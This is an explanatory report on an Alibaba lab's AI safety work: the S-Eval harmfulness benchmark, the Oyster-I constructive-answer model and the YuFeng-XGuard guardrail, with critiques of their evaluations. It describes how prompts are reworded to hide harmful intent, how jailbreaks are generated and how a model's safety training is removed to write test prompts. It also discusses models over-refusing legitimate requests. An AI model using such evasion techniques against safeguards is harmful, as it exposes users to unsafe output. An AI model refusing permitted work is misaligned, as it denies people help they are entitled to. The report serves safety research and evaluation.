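*Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, a good example of the image work, appeared in May 2021, two months before Alibaba announced the lab. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open toolkit, based on this line of research, for training, testing and analysing robust vision models. Alibaba had already named the toolkit in its 2024 ESG report, so the paper describes older work.

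### S-Eval

Xue, Yuefeng Chen and Xiaofeng Mao, who co-wrote EasyRobust, also worked on *S-Eval* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether language models give harmful answers. It uses two versions of Qwen-14B-Chat with further training, one to write the test prompts and one to judge the answers. The work appeared in 2025 at ISSTA, a software-testing conference.

Ordinary chat models are bad at writing such prompts because they have learned to refuse. GPT-4 refused 80% of the team's requests for prompts about crime. The team therefore removed the safety behavior from its own prompt-writing model by training it on examples from people with many years of experience in content review, the kind of work AAIG grew out of.

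The prompt writer can start from the definition of a risk or from facts about it gathered online. It can also reword an existing prompt to hide the intent, for instance by turning a question about making drugs into an academic chemistry discussion. After a filter removed near-duplicates and harmless prompts, 20,000 basic prompts remained, half in Chinese and half in English, covering 102 kinds of risk. The writer also turned each one into ten jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training, bringing the total to 220,000.

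The judge labels each answer safe or unsafe and explains why. The team trained it on 100,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and corrected by specialists, then compared its labels with human labels on 2,000 answers. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe answers and on unsafe answers) was 92.2% in Chinese and 88.2% in English, compared with 78.0% and 72.4% for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was rarely wrong when it labelled an answer unsafe, but it missed about half of the answers that the annotators considered unsafe, possibly just because it applied a narrower definition of harm.

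Yuan and colleagues then tested 21 language models on 2,000 of the basic prompts. Baidu's ErnieBot-4.0 did best, with 79.7% safe answers in Chinese and 87.6% in English. Qwen-72B-Chat scored 73.1% and 71.5%, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 57.7% and 60.0%. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, GPT-4-Turbo had scored over 94% in both languages. Larger models were safer only up to a point, and in all three families that the team compared by size, the largest model scored lower than a smaller one. Scores also varied by language. Baichuan2-13B-Chat, for example, scored 77.4% in English but 33.9% in Korean.

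These figures do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the filter removed prompts that a group of models answered safely with high confidence. The same judge supplied the filter's confidence figures and the final scores, so any systematic error it makes affects both which prompts were kept and how answers were scored.

Yuan and colleagues report that an unnamed "industrial partner", presumably Alibaba, uses S-Eval to test several language models that serve millions of users. They do not say whether a poor result can delay a model's release.

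### Oyster-I

S-Eval's judge counts a plain refusal as safe. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Oyster-I* that refusing can do harm. Many risky questions come from people who are distressed or mistaken, such as a worried parent asking about an unproven remedy for a child. After a refusal, they may keep rewording the question or go to a less careful source. The team cites general psychological research in support and wants the model to decline the dangerous part of a request while helping with the need behind it. *Oyster I*, the model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, makes the same case. It uses a message from a suicidal user as its example and calls for a compassionate reply with sources of support.

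Duan and colleagues describe a conversation as a game in which the model moves first and the user reacts, so the model should choose its answer with the reaction in mind. In training, they scored each answer as:

constructive score = satisfaction − 2 × risk

The satisfaction score runs from 0 to 1 and combines marks of −1, 0 or +1 for politeness, willingness to help, completing the task, coherence and useful detail. In one example, a student asks for a pirated copy of Photoshop less than 48 hours before a thesis defence. A bare refusal gets 0 for politeness and coherence and −1 for each of the other three. The total is −3 on a scale from −5 to 5, which converts to a score of 0.2. Suggesting a free, legal image editor would raise satisfaction without adding risk.

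To produce better answers for training, the team split the reasoning into four steps: what the user wants, what kind of risk is involved, which safety rules apply and how to reply. One evaluator comments on a draft's safety and another on how satisfying it is. Safety comments can change any part of the reply strategy, but satisfaction comments cannot change the parts that keep the reply safe.

In one example, a food manufacturer asks what to add so that customers keep coming back. The first draft recommends additives that make people crave the food, the second is a refusal, and the third gives advice on flavour, texture and honest marketing. The team paired better drafts with worse ones and trained the model to prefer the better ones. The released model has about 15 billion parameters and, judging by its file name, started from a DeepSeek model.

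The team also wrote a benchmark of 383 queries, of which 101 were harmless, 182 were risky but well meant, and 100 were hostile. Oyster-I got a constructive score of 0.5627, behind GPT-5's 0.6075 but ahead of every other open model tested. Oyster-I answered the most dangerous queries safely 93.94% of the time, compared with 79.00% for GPT-5.

Duan and colleagues used separate evaluators for training and testing, but they designed both the score and the benchmark. Their game also counts user satisfaction as a gain for the developer, because a satisfied user is more likely to keep using the model. However, a suicidal person who keeps chatting is not necessarily any safer. The evaluators are given only the question and the answer, so a high score means that the reply looks kind and useful, but it is weak evidence that the reply helped.

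### YuFeng-XGuard

Oyster-I's training improves one model's answers, but an operator can put a guardrail in front of any language model. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AAIG's guardrail, which can check a user's prompt, a model's answer or both together. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, both built on Qwen3.

XGuard chooses among 29 labels, one for "safe" and 28 for risk categories. Each label is a single token, the unit of text that a language model generates in one step, so the label is ready after the first step. The token's probability serves as the model's confidence. The operator sets a threshold for each category, and the system treats the text as unsafe if the confidence reaches that threshold.

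In a hypothetical example, a children's app and a legal research tool both use XGuard. A user of each asks how shoplifters remove security tags from clothes, and XGuard labels the question "Property Infringement" with a confidence of 0.62 both times. The children's app blocks the question because its threshold for that category is 0.30. The legal research tool, whose users often read about theft, allows it because its threshold is 0.90.

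The thresholds apply only when the most likely label is a risk. In one of the paper's demonstrations, XGuard labelled a text sympathetic to an armed group as safe, with a confidence of 0.45. The other labels therefore had a combined probability of more than half, but lowering their thresholds would not have blocked the text. A cautious operator could add up the probabilities of all the risk categories instead.

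Lin and colleagues also call the confidence scores "calibrated", which would mean that verdicts with a confidence of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. They report no test of this.

#### The explanation

An operator who wants an explanation can let the model keep writing after it gives its verdict. The explanation is useful to a moderator but cannot influence the verdict.

In an experiment with 2 million training samples, the team also tried having the model explain before deciding. This lowered its score on checking answers from 80.6 to 78.3, which suggests that the explanations did not reliably lead to the right verdict. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts raised the explain-first score to 80.9, but the team left it out of the final model because it made little difference to quick verdicts. The explanations are therefore best read as arguments for a verdict, and may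 not show how the model reached it.

#### Training and changeable rules

XGuard's main training set has 2.8 million samples but fewer distinct texts, because the team put each text into several instruction formats. The texts came from public safety datasets, with S-Eval as a key source. Where a dataset had only prompts, other language models, including some with their safety training removed, wrote the answers. One large model labelled the samples and a more capable one checked the labels. The team also translated some of the data to cover 25 languages. They then trained the 0.6B model to imitate the 8B model.

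Operators of the 8B model can also write rules into its instructions to add a category or to widen or narrow an existing one. To teach the model to follow such rules, the team had a larger model write rules that either kept or reversed the original verdict on a text. They then trained XGuard to judge the text by the rule, even when the rule contradicted what XGuard had learned about that kind of text.

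One XGuard demonstration resembles the lab's early work policing marketplaces. In it, a shopping platform bans hunting tools and other goods, and XGuard flags a request for sales copy about a mousetrap that can also catch weasels.

The team measured this ability with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that break a rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags). On a test with new rules for online shopping, XGuard scored 0.91, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B. Qwen3-8B, a general model, scored 0.92 when it reasoned at length before answering, which takes much more computation.

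Changing the scope of an existing category was harder. XGuard scored 0.75, compared with 0.67 for OpenAI's model. XGuard's precision was only 0.65, so about a third of the items it flagged were acceptable under the new rules.

### How much S-Eval helps XGuard's scores

XGuard's categories and much of its training material come from S-Eval, which is also one of the tests used to evaluate it. XGuard therefore has an advantage even if no test prompt was in its training data, because it learned the same definitions of harm that the test uses. Lin and colleagues do not describe a check for overlapping prompts.

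The table gives average F1 scores, in per cent, with and without the S-Eval test. The averages without S-Eval are recalculated from the published scores. Qwen3Guard, made by Qwen's developers, has a strict mode and a loose mode, which treat borderline content differently.

| Model | Prompts, all 10 tests | Prompts, without S-Eval | Answers, all 7 tests | Answers, without S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
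| XGuard-8B | 82.8 | 81.7 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| XGuard-0.6B | 82.5 | 81.5 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 78.1 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 77.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 79.4 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.3 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 77.2 | 76.3 | 81.8 | 81.0 |

Without S-Eval, Qwen3Guard's loose mode overtakes XGuard-8B on answers. XGuard-8B still leads PolyGuard by about three points on prompts, but this lead comes from a single test of over-refusal, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. XGuard-8B scores 41.9 on that test and PolyGuard 10.3. On the other eight prompt tests, PolyGuard averages 87.2 and XGuard-8B 86.7. Blocking fewer harmless questions helps users, but the results do not show that XGuard is generally better at recognising dangerous ones.

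The jailbreak results have a similar weakness. XGuard-8B averaged 97.6 on prompts, compared with 94.2 for PolyGuard, but one of the three tests is from S-Eval and another from Alibaba's own security contest. On the third, StrongREJECT, most guardrails scored above 99, so it hardly separates them. The test for whether guardrails allow helpful, harmless answers uses only S-Eval 2.0.

Results were mixed on the multilingual tests, which do not use S-Eval. XGuard-8B led Qwen3Guard's loose mode on answers (83.8 against 82.6) but trailed Qwen3Guard's strict mode on prompts (83.9 against 85.7).

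The results for XGuard-0.6B are perhaps the most useful, because it has less than a tenth of the 8B version's parameters but scores within a point of it in every column of the table. Its small size makes it practical to check every message on a busy service.

### "Social Disruption" and Chinese content rules

The 2024 version of S-Eval has 25 categories at the level that XGuard uses, and XGuard has three more, all concerning minors. Most of the categories, such as drug crimes, malicious code and threats, would fit the policies of an American company. A less familiar one is "Social Disruption", which Lin and colleagues apply to calls for riots, "illegal assemblies" and anything else meant to seriously disturb social order or endanger the public.

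The phrase "disrupting social order" is common in Chinese law, and Chinese rules for internet services have long banned content that does this. The definition of an illegal assembly also varies by country. Where the authorities rarely permit protests, a call for a peaceful march could fall into this category.

It is unclear how much Chinese rules influenced the category. Yuan and colleagues wrote that they combined the policies of different countries and companies, but they cite only policies from the United States, the European Union, Google and OpenAI. None of XGuard's 28 categories is specifically about criticism of the state or its leaders. One of XGuard's sample rules reflects the Chinese setting more clearly. It covers praise for leaders of organisations that the United Nations or the Chinese government recognises as terrorist.

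An operator elsewhere could add a rule that peaceful protest is always safe, but this would only partly solve the problem. The model's instructions list the built-in categories without defining them. It learned their boundaries from labelled examples, so an operator has to find them by trial and error before knowing what to change. A new rule may also not work as intended, because precision on changes of scope is low, and the 0.6B model does not support such rules. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the default policy may need adjusting to local law and culture. They report scores for each test set but not for each category, so there is no published figure for how often XGuard flags peaceful protest.

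### Other releases

The lab's Hugging Face account also hosts a model called *SEAGLE*. Someone asked on its page how it relates to "Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding", a 2025 conference paper. Decoding is the step where a language model picks each next token, so SEAGLE may be meant to make a model safer while it is writing. In October 2025, Xue also co-wrote *Kelp*, described in its title as a "streaming safeguard", so there was already interest in catching harmful text before an answer is finished. dblp's record of Xue's papers, last updated on 23 February 2026, ends with XGuard.
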